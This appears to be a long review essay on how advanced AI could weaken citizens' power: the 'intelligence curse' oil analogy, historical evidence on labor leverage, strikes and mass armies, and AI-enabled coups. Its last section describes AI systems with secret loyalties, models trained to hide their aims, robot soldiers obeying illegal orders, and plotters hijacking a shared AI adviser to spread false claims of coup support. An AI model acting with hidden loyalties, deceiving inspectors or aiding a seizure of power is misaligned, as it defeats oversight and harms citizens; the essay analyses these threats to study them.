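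They acknowledge that they cannot prove this explanation, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the year they choose as the turning point. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if they choose 1980, and by 4.7 points if they choose 1984. Ross was also defending his own earlier result, although he used his critics' data.

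The dispute has continued. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*. Smith and Waldner (2021) reviewed the field in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* and found large differences between regions and substantial evidence against a political curse. Thad Dunning's research, summarized in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, found that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* supports the opposite view. Oil has probably helped some dictators stay in power since about 1980, but how much and where remain uncertain.

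Drago and Laine fear that democracies will neglect their citizens, but Andersen and Ross cite several studies in which oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democratic and has no average effect on countries that are already democracies. The studies also measure political institutions, not spending on schools or hospitals. In a LessWrong discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, one reader rejected the standard story of the resource curse. The reply quoted three scholars on how a state's sources of revenue shape its institutions, which explains how a curse could work but does not answer the statistical objections.

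### Norway and Oman

Norway gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil and has invested the proceeds in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine credit this to its institutions. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and an active press. They also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but countries that were already fairly democratic did not.

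*Oil "Rents" and Political Development* lists other studies with similar findings, in which the effect of oil depends on how capable the state was beforehand or how good its institutions were. In a rival group of studies on the same list, resource money strengthens whatever kind of government is already in place. If that is right, AI income could make democracies as well as dictatorships more secure, and a country's institutions when the money arrives would matter a great deal.

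The reader on LessWrong objected that Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo, the essays' main example of failure, differ in too many other ways to show that institutions explain their different outcomes. Income is one such difference. In Ross's model, a new oil field that exports $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income per person is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000. Norway was already both prosperous and democratic when it found oil, so its case cannot show whether prosperity or democracy protected it.

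Norway's government also still depended on its people. Most of its revenue came from sources other than oil, and its soldiers, judges and tax collectors were all human. Norway's history is therefore good evidence that strong institutions can handle a windfall, but much weaker evidence that they could handle a technology able to replace the people who staff them.

Oman shows that a dictatorship can also spend oil money on its people. Eibl and Hertog compare it with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income, slightly above $8,000 per person. Each country had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. Child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers like Oman's build welfare states to keep the public quiet when they face a credible threat of revolt.

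Drago and Laine doubt that this would work with AI. They argue that a ruler who gave in could always go back to repression, and that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make a revolt hopeless. But Oman's public services improved for some four decades, which suggests that such bargains can last. The point about surveillance and drones is more persuasive, but it doesn't depend on where the state gets its revenue, since a dictator who relied entirely on income taxes could use the same drones.

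Some later writers repeat the analogy without mentioning this variation. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman.

### How AI income differs from oil

Oil money now goes mostly to governments, while AI profits go to companies and their shareholders, and governments receive only what they can tax. In this respect, AI today looks more like oil before the 1970s, when private firms kept much of the profit. Andersen and Ross find no strong evidence of a resource curse in that period. Ross counted corporate taxes among the taxes associated with more democratic government, whereas Drago and Laine treat a growing reliance on them as a symptom of the intelligence curse.

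Drago and Laine propose a test for the intelligence curse based on where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average OECD country's revenue. Oil or mining supplies about 30 percent in Norway, a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. When other countries' budgets begin to look like these three, they write, the curse is taking hold. But Norway, their own example of success, would also test positive. A more informative test would check whether countries that come to rely on AI companies for revenue also spend less on schools and health than similar countries that do not.

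Private ownership does not remove the danger, because it may move power from the state to AI companies. Drago and Laine call AI developers the new rentiers, because a company whose systems did most of the work could collect a charge on most economic activity.

AI income is also more mobile than oil income, because a company can run its models in another country. Drago and Laine use this to support their argument, saying that a state that taxed AI heavily to pay its citizens an income might fall behind states that did not. But it also gives a cautious government a reason to keep its other taxpayers productive, in case the AI companies leave. Most countries also have no large AI company to tax. If their workers lost their wages, these governments would run short of money rather than collect easy income as rentier states do.

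Such countries are already negotiating for a place in the industry. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares their deals with the history of oil. Companies provide computing infrastructure, and governments offer land, energy and other resources in return. The chipmaker Nvidia has lobbied Japan to generate more electricity and has trained over 100,000 AI developers in India. So for now, a company that earns its money from AI still gains from investing in people, at least those who will build on its products.

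Kuwait can export its oil whether or not Kuwaitis can afford any. AI companies, by contrast, sell largely to other businesses, many of which sell to households, and households without wages buy less. Drago and Laine reply that the owners of land, energy, chips and robots could trade with one another and pursue their own aims, such as territory or a colony on Mars, while cafes and consumer brands went out of business. The economy could end up that way, but before it did, retailers, banks and advertisers would see their customers running out of money and would have strong reasons to lobby for payments to households.

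In other ways AI could be worse than oil. Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries because oil runs out, but AI does not run out and so gives governments no such reason. AI could also replace soldiers and officials, which oil cannot do.

### Wages, shares and tax revenue

Much of the essays' argument assumes that most people's wages collapse. Drago and Laine quote the researcher Matthew Barnett, who guessed a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence level before 2045. Several models from 2026 describe a milder outcome, in which labor's share of income falls but wages need not.

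In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI's effect on labor's share of income depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between workers and AI when one becomes cheaper. More AI lowers labor's share if the elasticity is above 1 and raises it if the elasticity is below 1. Wages follow a separate rule, so they can rise while labor's share falls. In the model's baseline, AI accounts for about 21 percent of what firms spend on workers and AI together, and labor receives 53 percent of total output. If AI's portion rose to half and nothing else changed, labor would receive about a third of output under the model's formula.

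*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) adds the possibility that automation creates new tasks for people. In the simulation, labor's share of income falls, then settles at about 40 percent if no new tasks appear, or about 60 percent if new tasks roughly offset the automation. According to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), labor's share in twelve industrialized countries is already above the level that would maximize wages, so a technology that lowered it would raise wages. This result assumes competitive markets and would not hold if the share fell because a few companies gained the power to overcharge.

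None of this settles how governments would behave, because a government can depend less on workers for revenue while collecting more from them. Suppose an economy doubles from 100 to 200 while labor's share drops from 60 percent to 40, and the state taxes labor income at 30 percent and all other income at 20 percent. Revenue from labor rises from 18 to 24, but other revenue rises from 8 to 24, so labor's part of the total falls from 69 percent to 50. Workers lose some of their importance as taxpayers, but schools may be as profitable for the state as before, or more so.

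Earlier technology also shifted income from labor to capital, according to research reviewed in *What is Work For?* (2026), but industrial states still built schools. A fall in labor's share of income does not produce the curse unless education also stops adding much to what people earn.

*AI and the Economy* (2026) makes the optimistic case that growth from AI enlarges the tax base, so governments can collect more without raising rates. They can spend the money on public goods, which help the economy grow further. Drago and Laine would accept that governments could afford this, but they doubt that governments would want to, at least where the spending serves only people. Roads and power stations help AI companies too, so governments seem more likely to keep funding them than primary schools. *Resolving the automation paradox* is closer to the essays. It warns that democracy may be in danger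 if workers own little of the capital, but cites Norway's fund as a counterexample.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* urges governments to tax AI use soon, before they lose the incentive to do so. But if incentives decide what governments do, a later government could keep the tax and cancel the benefits it pays for.

Another reader in the LessWrong discussion thought that Drago and Laine put far too much weight on slow economic forces. The reader argued that people are more likely to lose control to other people through a coup, propaganda or lobbying than through a lack of economic power. One of the essayists answered that economic incentives act through competition between states, and that a crisis can greatly speed this up, as the world wars did. The essays give an ancient example from MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so small elites with bronze weapons dominated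 the battlefield and the rest of the population. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and power spread more widely.

The essayist added that leaders who foresee these incentives may act on them before competition forces them to. The reader replied that rapid change and crises would also make coups and propaganda more effective. That seems right, so the essayist's argument shows that the curse could take hold quickly, but not that it would do so before the other dangers.

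### Avert, diffuse, democratize

Drago and Laine's remedy begins with averting AI catastrophes, both to prevent the harm itself and to keep governments from centralizing control of AI. They expect that governments would take central control of the technology after a major attack or accident, and that whoever held that control would have little need of anyone else. They therefore want defenses that work without central control. Companies that make DNA to order would screen orders for dangerous sequences, cities would test wastewater for new pathogens, and programmers would use AI to rewrite insecure software. They want governments to fund this work on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the American program that sped Covid vaccines into production.

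Diffusing AI means spreading both the technology and the income from it. For the next few years, *The Intelligence Curse* favors tools that make workers more productive over systems that replace them. It treats this as a temporary measure that gives people time to build businesses and pass laws while their work is still needed. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse* also uses the oil analogy and recommends making AI available to everyone.

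In the long run, each person would have an AI agent trained to their own judgment and knowledge. The agent would earn money, and the state would tax its owner. This would restore the state's incentive to invest in people only if an educated owner's agent earned more than an uneducated owner's. If an agent earned 100 a year for anyone who owned one, the state would again depend on its citizens for revenue, which might give them some political weight, but teaching them to read would not bring in any more tax. Drago and Laine expect people's taste and local knowledge to keep adding to what their agents earn. They give reasons for thinking so in the near term, but much less support for the period when AI surpasses people at nearly everything.

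Another proposal would forbid AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. This would keep people formally in charge of the economy but do little for those who own nothing.

Democratizing means using political pressure to keep governments accountable to citizens as financial pressure weakens. In the school example, a party that closed the schools would lose more votes at the next election. The proposals include campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws, faster courts and legislatures, and AI tools that track which companies have lobbied for a bill. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a response to the essays, also proposes citizens' assemblies whose members are chosen by lot.

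Drago and Laine concede that reforms like these would not be stable on their own, because the curse weakens the incentive to maintain them. They therefore want governments to prepare before people lose their economic value. Options include a constitutional duty to meet basic needs and a public fund that owns part of the highly automated companies and must pay a fixed percentage directly to citizens. A fund already making payments would be harder to abolish than a planned one, because every recipient would notice if the payments stopped.

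## Labor leverage: what citizens lose when their work is not needed

Labor leverage is about what people can win by refusing to work, fight or run government offices, while the intelligence curse is mainly about the revenue they bring in.

People's leverage over the state does not always match the tax they pay. Soldiers and prison guards cost the treasury more than they pay in tax, but a government would be in trouble within days if they all stayed home. A retired shareholder may pay a lot of tax but have no work to withhold. A state could therefore replace all the lost income tax with a tax on AI companies, and its citizens would still have less power than before.

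### From a stoppage to a concession

In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went on strike. Within three days the port employers had offered raises of about 62 percent over six years, and the contract that the dockworkers ratified in 2025 also limited automation. The argument about labor leverage generalizes from cases like this one:

1. Powerful people or organizations need others to work for them.
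2. Those others can withhold their work, usually by acting together.
3. A stoppage costs the powerful more than a concession would.
4. The powerful therefore concede, rather than wait, find replacements or use force.

Strikes could stop succeeding while people still have jobs, well before AI made their work unnecessary. Suppose a port strike costs the owners 50 a day, the strikers can hold out for ten days, and meeting their demand would cost 300. Refusing costs the owners 500, so they give in. If software and automatic cranes can keep half the port running, refusing costs only 250, so the owners wait. In this example, the strikers lose their leverage once machines can cover more than 40 percent of the work.

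Workers with rare skills can win concessions without a strike. Drago and Laine point to Silicon Valley companies that gave programmers free meals and laundry service because the programmers could leave for a competitor. Large projects also depend on many people's consent. Hadshar (2025) notes in *Extreme power concentration* that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders of such projects have to convince their staff that the work is good, or at least acceptable, which they would not have to do with an AI workforce.

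AI could give a few workers more leverage. If most of the economy ran on data centers, the technicians who kept the power and cooling on could shut most of it down. But they might use that leverage only to raise their own pay, and the owners would have a strong reason to automate their jobs next.

To have leverage, workers must also be able to refuse to work. When they cannot, a ruler's need for them can make their lives worse. Slave owners and feudal lords depended completely on other people's labor, so they used force to keep workers from leaving. *Landowners and Democracy* tests what it describes as the most robust finding in earlier research on the subject, that powerful landowners who rely on such labor obstruct democracy. It measures, from 1930 onward, the share of the population who work in farming and depend on an employer or landlord for access to land.

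### Factory workers and the spread of democracy

The sociologist Adaner Usmani tested whether workers' power to disrupt the economy helps bring about democracy. He summarizes his 2018 article in *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2019). He argues that governments depend on investment for revenue, so a rich person can pressure the state without anyone's help by investing less. Poor people can withhold only their work, and one person's absence changes little, so they have to coordinate. Coordinating is easier in a large workplace or a key industry than on scattered farms.

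Usmani therefore measured the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing, mining, construction and transport, where the labor movement has traditionally been strongest. His data cover dozens of countries over much of the modern period. Other things equal, countries became more democratic as this share rose, and a strong landlord class held democracy back. These were the most consistent explanations he found, though he also found some evidence that education and democratic neighbors helped.

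His measure counts jobs, not strikes. Countries with many factory workers also tend to have large cities, newspapers and political parties, so it is hard to separate the workers' effect from that of everything else that came with industry. The decline of factory work in the United States is a partial test in reverse. Factories employed about three in ten American payroll workers in the early 1950s and employ fewer than one in ten today, but the country still holds competitive elections. The test is only partial because Americans moved into other necessary jobs, such as nursing, teaching and truck driving, where workers can also strike, while AI might leave them without any necessary work.

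Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) studied protest more directly in *Who Revolts?*, using data they gathered on movements against governments around the world from 1900 to 2006. They recorded which social group dominated each movement and compared how often democracy followed different kinds of movements and periods with no mass movement. Democracy most often followed movements dominated by industrial workers, and this result held up when the researchers allowed for other explanations. The evidence for middle-class movements was mixed. Their summary, *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019), adds that peasant movements rarely led to democratic reform.

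Everyone needs food, so peasants' work was at least as necessary as factory work. Dahlum and colleagues suggest that peasants may have lacked either the power to change the regime or the wish for democracy. Industrial workers could coordinate through unions, international labor networks and social democratic parties. If organization matters this much, AI would weaken citizens politically in part by emptying the workplaces where they learn to act together, and citizens who stayed organized without jobs might keep some of their power. Dahlum and colleagues can't rule out that workers join movements mainly when a government already looks weak.

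Later events have also weakened its main example. Dahlum and colleagues contrast Tunisia, where organized labor belonged to the coalition that steered the country to democracy after the Arab Spring, with Egypt, where the movement drew mainly on urban professionals and failed. But organized labor could not stop Tunisia's president from suspending parliament in 2021 and later rewriting the constitution to strengthen his own office.

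### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

Governments have needed soldiers as well as workers. In *Taxing the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage (2015) compared top income tax rates in 20 countries at five-year intervals from 1800 to 2013. They found that mass mobilization for war raised the top rate, but giving all men the vote did not. The increase from mobilization was about 17 percentage points when they compared each country with itself over time, and about 15 when they instead took account of the previous rate.

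In Britain, a person with an income of £10,000 paid 8 percent of it in taxes of all kinds in 1913 and 42.5 percent in 1918. For a person with an income of £100, the share rose from 5.4 to 9.9 percent. In Canada, the finance minister was still rejecting an income tax in April 1917. The government announced conscription in May, labor groups called for the "conscription of wealth", and the government introduced an income tax bill in July.

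Scheve and Stasavage had reached similar results for inheritance taxes in *Democracy, War, and Wealth*. In *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), they reported that, without a war, taxes did not systematically become much more progressive even after a left-wing government took office.

These findings count against the view that votes alone protect people, but they do not show that votes are useless. When Scheve and Stasavage compared each country with itself, mobilization raised the top tax rate by about 24 points in countries with competitive elections and by only about 1 point in the others. Being needed may therefore help people most when they can also vote, although in Scheve and Stasavage's alternative calculation the gap was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

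Scheve and Stasavage argue that people support taxing the rich when the state has treated citizens unequally, for example by drafting poor men while the rich stayed home and profited. They do not argue that soldiers won higher taxes by threatening to stop fighting, so their explanation is not really about leverage, either. People without jobs could also appeal to unequal treatment. If a government gave AI companies cheap land and electricity while their products put people out of work, citizens could say the companies owed them compensation. But Scheve and Stasavage warn that such arguments persuade only when the unequal treatment is real.

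*The Costs of War* (Tchaouchev, 2025) tested the fairness explanation within one country. Tchaouchev mapped the home addresses of 839,626 British soldiers who died in the First World War and estimated the death rate among conscripts in each of the 509 constituencies of England and Wales. Left-wing parties gained 0.47 percentage points more of the vote between 1918 and 1935 for each additional percentage point in a constituency's death rate. He calculates that a death rate 3 points higher would have given the left another 91 seats over the period, or about one in forty of those contested. Members of Parliament from areas with more deaths were also more likely to support progressive taxes in 424 votes on tax bills, and the effect was strongest among Conservatives.

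By then the war was over and nobody could threaten to stop fighting, which means people continued to win concessions through elections after the state had stopped needing their service. Tchaouchev does not rule out that governments also raised taxes on the rich to pay war debts. He also cites research on Germany, where areas with more war deaths gave more support to the extreme right, which suggests that a sense of unfair sacrifice can move politics in different directions.

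Other evidence fits the leverage explanation more closely. *Martial Origins of Democracy*, by Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, reports that conscription made governments more likely to extend the vote, but only during wars, when they had called up their armies. It also reports that conscription had no connection with other aspects of democracy. *War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin, 2020) found that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. If AI makes its owners much richer, they should find it easier to resist such taxes.

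Technology has already ended, or at least greatly reduced, governments' need for mass armies. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) covers thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before railways, an army of a million would have run out of food within reach and starved. Railways let states supply armies of up to a tenth of their population, and mobilization rose sharply after 1859, when an army first used railways on a large scale. It fell after about 1970, as missiles and guidance systems let states strike precisely from a distance. Countries with more railway mobilized more people, and countries with cruise missiles mobilized fewer, though Onorato and colleagues are less sure of the missile finding.

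The end of conscription gives some idea of what a loss of leverage might look like. The United States ended the draft in 1973. Its top income tax rate fell from 91 percent in the 1950s to 37 percent today, but nobody lost the vote because the army no longer needed them. Public social spending rose as a share of GDP in most rich countries, and much of it went to retired people. Governments did not abandon the people they no longer needed as soldiers, but those people were still workers.

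### Why elites gave poor people the vote

Poor people can threaten revolution as well as strikes. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, asked why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them. They argue that the rich feared a revolution and could not prevent one by promising money, because a revolution is possible only at certain times and the rich have no reason to keep paying once the danger passes. If poor people can vote, they can set the tax rate themselves and make the payments last.

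This invented example follows the rules of their model. Four-fifths of the population are poor and earn 50 a year each, while the rich earn 300 each. The highest practical tax is 40 percent, and if the state divides the revenue equally, each poor person ends up with 70. A revolution would destroy about half the economy and leave each poor person with 60 a year. Poor people who receive nothing will revolt when they can, because 60 is more than 50, but they will not revolt if they have the vote, which gets them 70.

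Suppose the rich keep power but promise to pay the full amount whenever a revolution is possible, which happens in a fraction q of years. If people value each year's income at nine-tenths of the previous year's, this promise is worth as much to them as a steady income of 52 + 18q.

| Share of years in which revolt is possible | What the promise is worth | What the rich do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 55.6 | Extend the vote, since 55.6 is less than 60 |
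| 44 percent | about 60 | On the borderline |
| 80 percent | 66.4 | Keep power and make payments |

Surprisingly, people who are rarely able to revolt get the vote, because they have no other way to make the rich keep their word. People who are often able to revolt get money instead. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of its time, introduced a welfare state.

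The power to threaten revolt does not depend on having a job. In 1830, English farm laborers broke the threshing machines that were taking their winter jobs, and their riots added to the alarm that preceded the Reform Act of 1832, though the act did not give the laborers the vote. Usmani disagrees with Acemoglu and Robinson about how the poor won democracy. He thinks they did it by disrupting the economy from within, not by threatening an unexpected rebellion. If he is right, mass unemployment would itself take away people's power, whereas on Acemoglu and Robinson's account people would lose it only when AI made revolt hopeless.

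In the example, that would take a fairly small change. If the fighting or the machines' defenses left poor people with less than 50 each after a revolution, they would no longer revolt even if they received nothing. But AI could also make revolution more tempting. Acemoglu and Robinson note that human skills may be harder to seize than other assets, so an economy that consisted largely of data centers would offer more to anyone able to capture them.

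The model makes two strong assumptions, that a revolution always succeeds if people attempt it and that the rich can never take back the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson defend the second by arguing that it is difficult to exclude people once they have formed political parties. Researchers who study labor leverage ask whether it would still be difficult after AI had replaced those people at work.

There is also a historical objection. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* quotes Roger Congleton, who points out that countries adopted liberal reforms between 1830 and 1930 under their existing constitutional rules. No country had a large revolt before every reform, and many large demonstrations achieved nothing obvious. Defenders of the theory answer that elites respond to the threat of revolution, even if no revolt follows. That is reasonable,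 but it makes the theory hard to test. Researchers have tried to solve this problem by using revolutions in other countries to measure how much elites feared one at home.

### Unions, parties and employers

Power resources theory applies similar reasoning to welfare states. Its central idea is that different balances of power between classes produce different kinds of welfare state (Campillo and Sola, 2020, *Power Resources Theory*). An employer has capital, while a single employee has little except the ability to work. Employees gain power through numbers, by forming unions and voting for allied parties.

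Workers with strong political parties can pursue their aims through parliament and need to strike less often. A fall in strikes would therefore not prove that AI had weakened workers. They might have given up, or they might be getting what they wanted by other means.

The theory's best-known advocate, the Swedish sociologist Walter Korpi, defended it in *Power Resources and Employer-Centered Approaches in Explanations of Welfare States* (2006). Peter Swenson and others had argued that employers played a central part in building welfare states, and Korpi replied that employers had often opposed them. Campillo and Sola report that scholars increasingly question how much the theory can explain.

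The argument about AI does not depend much on which side of this debate is right. If workers forced employers to accept welfare states, they succeeded partly because employers needed their labor. If employers wanted welfare states, one likely reason is that they needed healthy and skilled staff. AI would weaken both motives. Citizens would still have the vote, but parties that have relied on unions for money and volunteers would have to find both elsewhere.

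### Pensioners, party competition and old rights

Retired people are the obvious counterexample to the claim that power depends on work, since they have no work to withhold but vote in large numbers. In July 2024, the British government announced it would withdraw a winter fuel payment from about 10 million pensioners. It lost support over the decision, and in June 2025 it restored the payment for about three-quarters of pensioners.

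Pensioners benefit from workers' hope of the same treatment later, and also from their own past work, which leads voters to see a pension as earned. British benefit rates suggest that this perception matters. In 2025–26 the full new state pension was about £230 a week, two and a half times the roughly £92 that a single unemployed adult over 25 received before any help with rent.

The first people to lose their jobs to AI might look like early retirees, with decades of contributions behind them. Their children might never have a job and would look more like the long-term unemployed. They would also be a majority, which the unemployed have never been, so they could win elections if elections still decided who governed. The pensioner example therefore shows only that people can do well without working in a functioning democracy. A democracy might not keep functioning if hardly anyone worked,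 because AI could also replace the officials who count the votes and the police who enforce the result.

Another objection is that politicians often extended the vote for their own reasons. Aidt and Franck describe two such theories. In one, a faction of the elite expects new voters to support it. In the other, elites expect a wider electorate to shift public spending in a direction they favor. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values and competition within the elite contributed, especially to votes for women. But they maintain that the threat of revolution was the main reason Britain, France, Germany and Sweden gave the vote to poorer people.

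Party competition can also succeed where strikes fail. In 2023 the French government raised the pension age from 62 to 64 despite months of strikes and large protests. In late 2025 a minority government suspended the change because it needed Socialist votes in parliament. This is evidence against versions of the argument in which votes are worthless without the power to stop work. But the French government could lose office, and labor leverage matters most when rulers are deciding whether to let themselves be removed.

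The strongest evidence against the argument is that rights often outlast the conditions that produced them. Men kept the vote after armies no longer needed them, as did residents of factory towns after the factories closed. In *Mass Mobilization and the Durability of New Democracies*, Kadivar (2018) studied 112 young democracies in 80 countries over the past half-century and found that those that grew out of mass mobilization were more likely to survive than the rest. He attributes this largely to the organizations people have to build during a long campaign, which later help hold the new government to account.

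That suggests rights last because people can still defend them, not simply because they were written into law. But all 112 democracies also needed their citizens' work throughout. Past technologies took away one kind of leverage at a time, as when missiles replaced conscripts who still had jobs in civilian life. People have never lost their importance as workers, soldiers and officials all at once, so history can't settle whether their rights would survive that.

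### Jobs, pay and unions so far

Evidence from 2025 gives limited support to the premise that AI is making workers dispensable. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found in American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not decline similarly. This fits Drago and Laine's prediction that companies will stop hiring beginners before they dismiss experienced staff.

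Other researchers found much smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours through 2024. The Budget Lab at Yale found in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was not changing unusually fast by the standards of earlier technologies. These findings do not necessarily conflict with the others, because a decline limited to young people in a few occupations could easily disappear in national averages. AI systems have also become much more capable since the researchers gathered their data.

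Most of the fall in labor's share of American income came before modern chatbots existed. So did most of the fall in union membership, from 20 percent of American employees in 1983 to 10 percent in 2024. AI is therefore arriving when workers are already weak by historical standards, but these figures do not show that AI weakened them.

Recent writing on AI and workers' political power consists mostly of predictions. Hadshar makes much the same argument as Drago and Laine about governments' incentives, but also describes forces that work the other way, such as competition that gives ordinary consumers access to better AI, or AI tools that support more direct democracy. No one has yet measured either possible effect.

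Employment figures are an indirect way to look for a loss of leverage, since people can lose it while keeping their jobs, as in the port example. It would be more useful to record how much of a company's or ministry's work continues during a strike, and whether strikers in occupations exposed to AI win less than they used to.

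## AI-enabled coups: seizing power without human cooperation

Soldiers can stop a leader within hours by withholding cooperation. On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out. The troops held back, 190 lawmakers voted the decree down, and martial law ended about six hours after it began. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders passively.

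Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove a check on coups, the need for human cooperation, even in established democracies. Davidson and Finnveden did most of the research while working at Open Philanthropy, but the paper does not represent Open Philanthropy's views.

A military coup is a sudden, illegal seizure of power by officers. In an executive coup, or self-coup, a leader already in office removes the courts, the legislature and other checks, usually bit by bit. Davidson and his co-authors think AI could make both kinds easier.

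*AI-Enabled Coups* considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. No such system existed when the paper was written. It estimates that by 2030 a leading company could run millions or even billions of copies of an AI as efficient as the human brain. That range is too wide to be a useful forecast, but even a million copies would do the work of nearly 5 million people, because each could work all 8,760 hours in a year, compared with about 1,800 for an American employee.

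### Loyalty, secrecy and exclusive access

An AI workforce could be openly loyal to one person. A head of state or general could use one in the army or civil service, and a chief executive could use one inside an AI company. Replacing people with AI would remove the check that Yoon ran into, which is that people can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell a journalist about it.

People can build such a system without planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, an army facing a foreign rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. Developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settle which takes priority. As a result, the robots will follow illegal orders from the head of state in some circumstances.

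An AI system with a secret loyalty would work like a human spy. An executive at a leading AI company is most likely to benefit, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign government might also try to use one. Secret loyalties would undermine inspection, because a defense ministry might test a system carefully, approve it and still not know whom it served.

In experiments, researchers have trained AI systems to hide their aims, but Davidson and his co-authors describe that deception as basic and easy to discover, and they expect detection to improve. They worry, however, that inspectors may have weaker AI than the company they inspect, or too little access to its systems and records.

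A few company executives or officials could also gain exclusive access to the most capable AI. They might use it to plan a political campaign, find gaps in constitutional law, break into military networks or develop weapons without human engineers who could report them. Opposition parties, courts and rival companies can normally hire advisers about as good as the government's, but exclusive access would end that rough equality.

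In episode 46 of AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI safety research, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent and called the number "very made up". He imagined two uncertain steps, each about 40 percent likely, for a combined probability of 16 percent. He then wondered whether his answer should be higher, because the plotters could come from a company or the government.

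### Counting accomplices

An invented example, not from the report, shows why replacing people might matter so much. A plotter needs every member of a group to take part, and each person independently agrees with probability 0.9. The chance that everyone agrees is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent, in a group of 50, and 0.9^5, or about 59 percent, in a group of 5. If AI could do the work of the other 45 people, the plotter would be more than 100 times as likely to recruit everyone needed.

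Singh (2014), in *Seizing Power*, treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each potential accomplice's best choice depends on what the others will do. Soldiers rarely want to fight their colleagues, and those who back the losing side may go to prison or die. Soldiers therefore try to join whichever side they expect to win.

A hypothetical lieutenant would rather keep the government. He would lose 10 points if he ended up on the defeated side, and another 2 from guilt if he betrayed the government. If the coup has a probability p of succeeding, he expects to lose 10p by staying loyal and 10(1 − p) + 2 by joining. He joins once p rises above 60 percent, even though he dislikes the plotters.

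Coup plotters try to look as though they have already won. They seize a radio station and announce that the army is behind them. Generals can call a meeting of senior officers, declare that everyone in the room supports the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Davidson explained on AXRP that a minority can win this way even if most soldiers oppose the coup, because none of them can safely find out that they are the majority.

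Suppose that half the time people hear a rumor that the coup will succeed, and each person agrees to cooperate with probability 0.99. The other half of the time they hear that it will fail, and each agrees with probability 0.81. The average probability is still 0.9.

| People the plot needs | Chance that all agree if they decide independently | Chance that all agree if they hear the same rumor |
|---|---|---|
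| 5 | 59 percent | 65 percent |
| 50 | 0.5 percent | 30 percent |

Cutting the number of accomplices from 50 to 5 now roughly doubles the plotter's chances, instead of multiplying them by more than 100. A plotter may gain more from controlling the rumor than from not needing accomplices.

### The evidence on why coups succeed

Singh assembled data on 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Much of the detail comes from Ghana, which had about ten coups or attempted coups, according to Anderson (2016). Success was strongly associated with the plotters' ability to appear in control. Sutton, who reviewed Singh's book for Australian Outlook, judged its data uniformly high in standard.

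The correlation alone cannot show that appearances decide whether coups succeed, because plotters with more support also find it easier to capture a radio station. The interviews help because participants could describe what they had believed at the time, but Ghana's officers may not have thought like officers elsewhere.

Two failed coups fit the theory well. In April 1961, four retired French generals took control of Algiers. President Charles de Gaulle told soldiers by radio and television not to obey them. Conscripts heard him on their transistor radios, many refused to cooperate, and the revolt collapsed within days. In July 2016, Turkish plotters captured the state broadcaster, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the public through a video call on a private channel, and the coup had largely failed by morning.

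Plotters have sometimes needed very few soldiers. Davidson and his co-authors cite the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and the ten soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. They also count the 1964 coup in Gabon as a success. There, 150 soldiers overthrew the president and kept the country's own forces from intervening, but French troops put him back in office within two days.

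These cases weaken the argument that AI matters because coups need many willing participants. Most of the people who matter only have to stay out of the way, and AI could still help plotters get them to do so. In one scenario in the Forethought report, most military personnel use the same AI adviser, and a few plotters take control of it and have it tell everyone that the coup has broad support. Given Singh's findings, this is among the report's more plausible scenarios, and it doesn't require a robot army.

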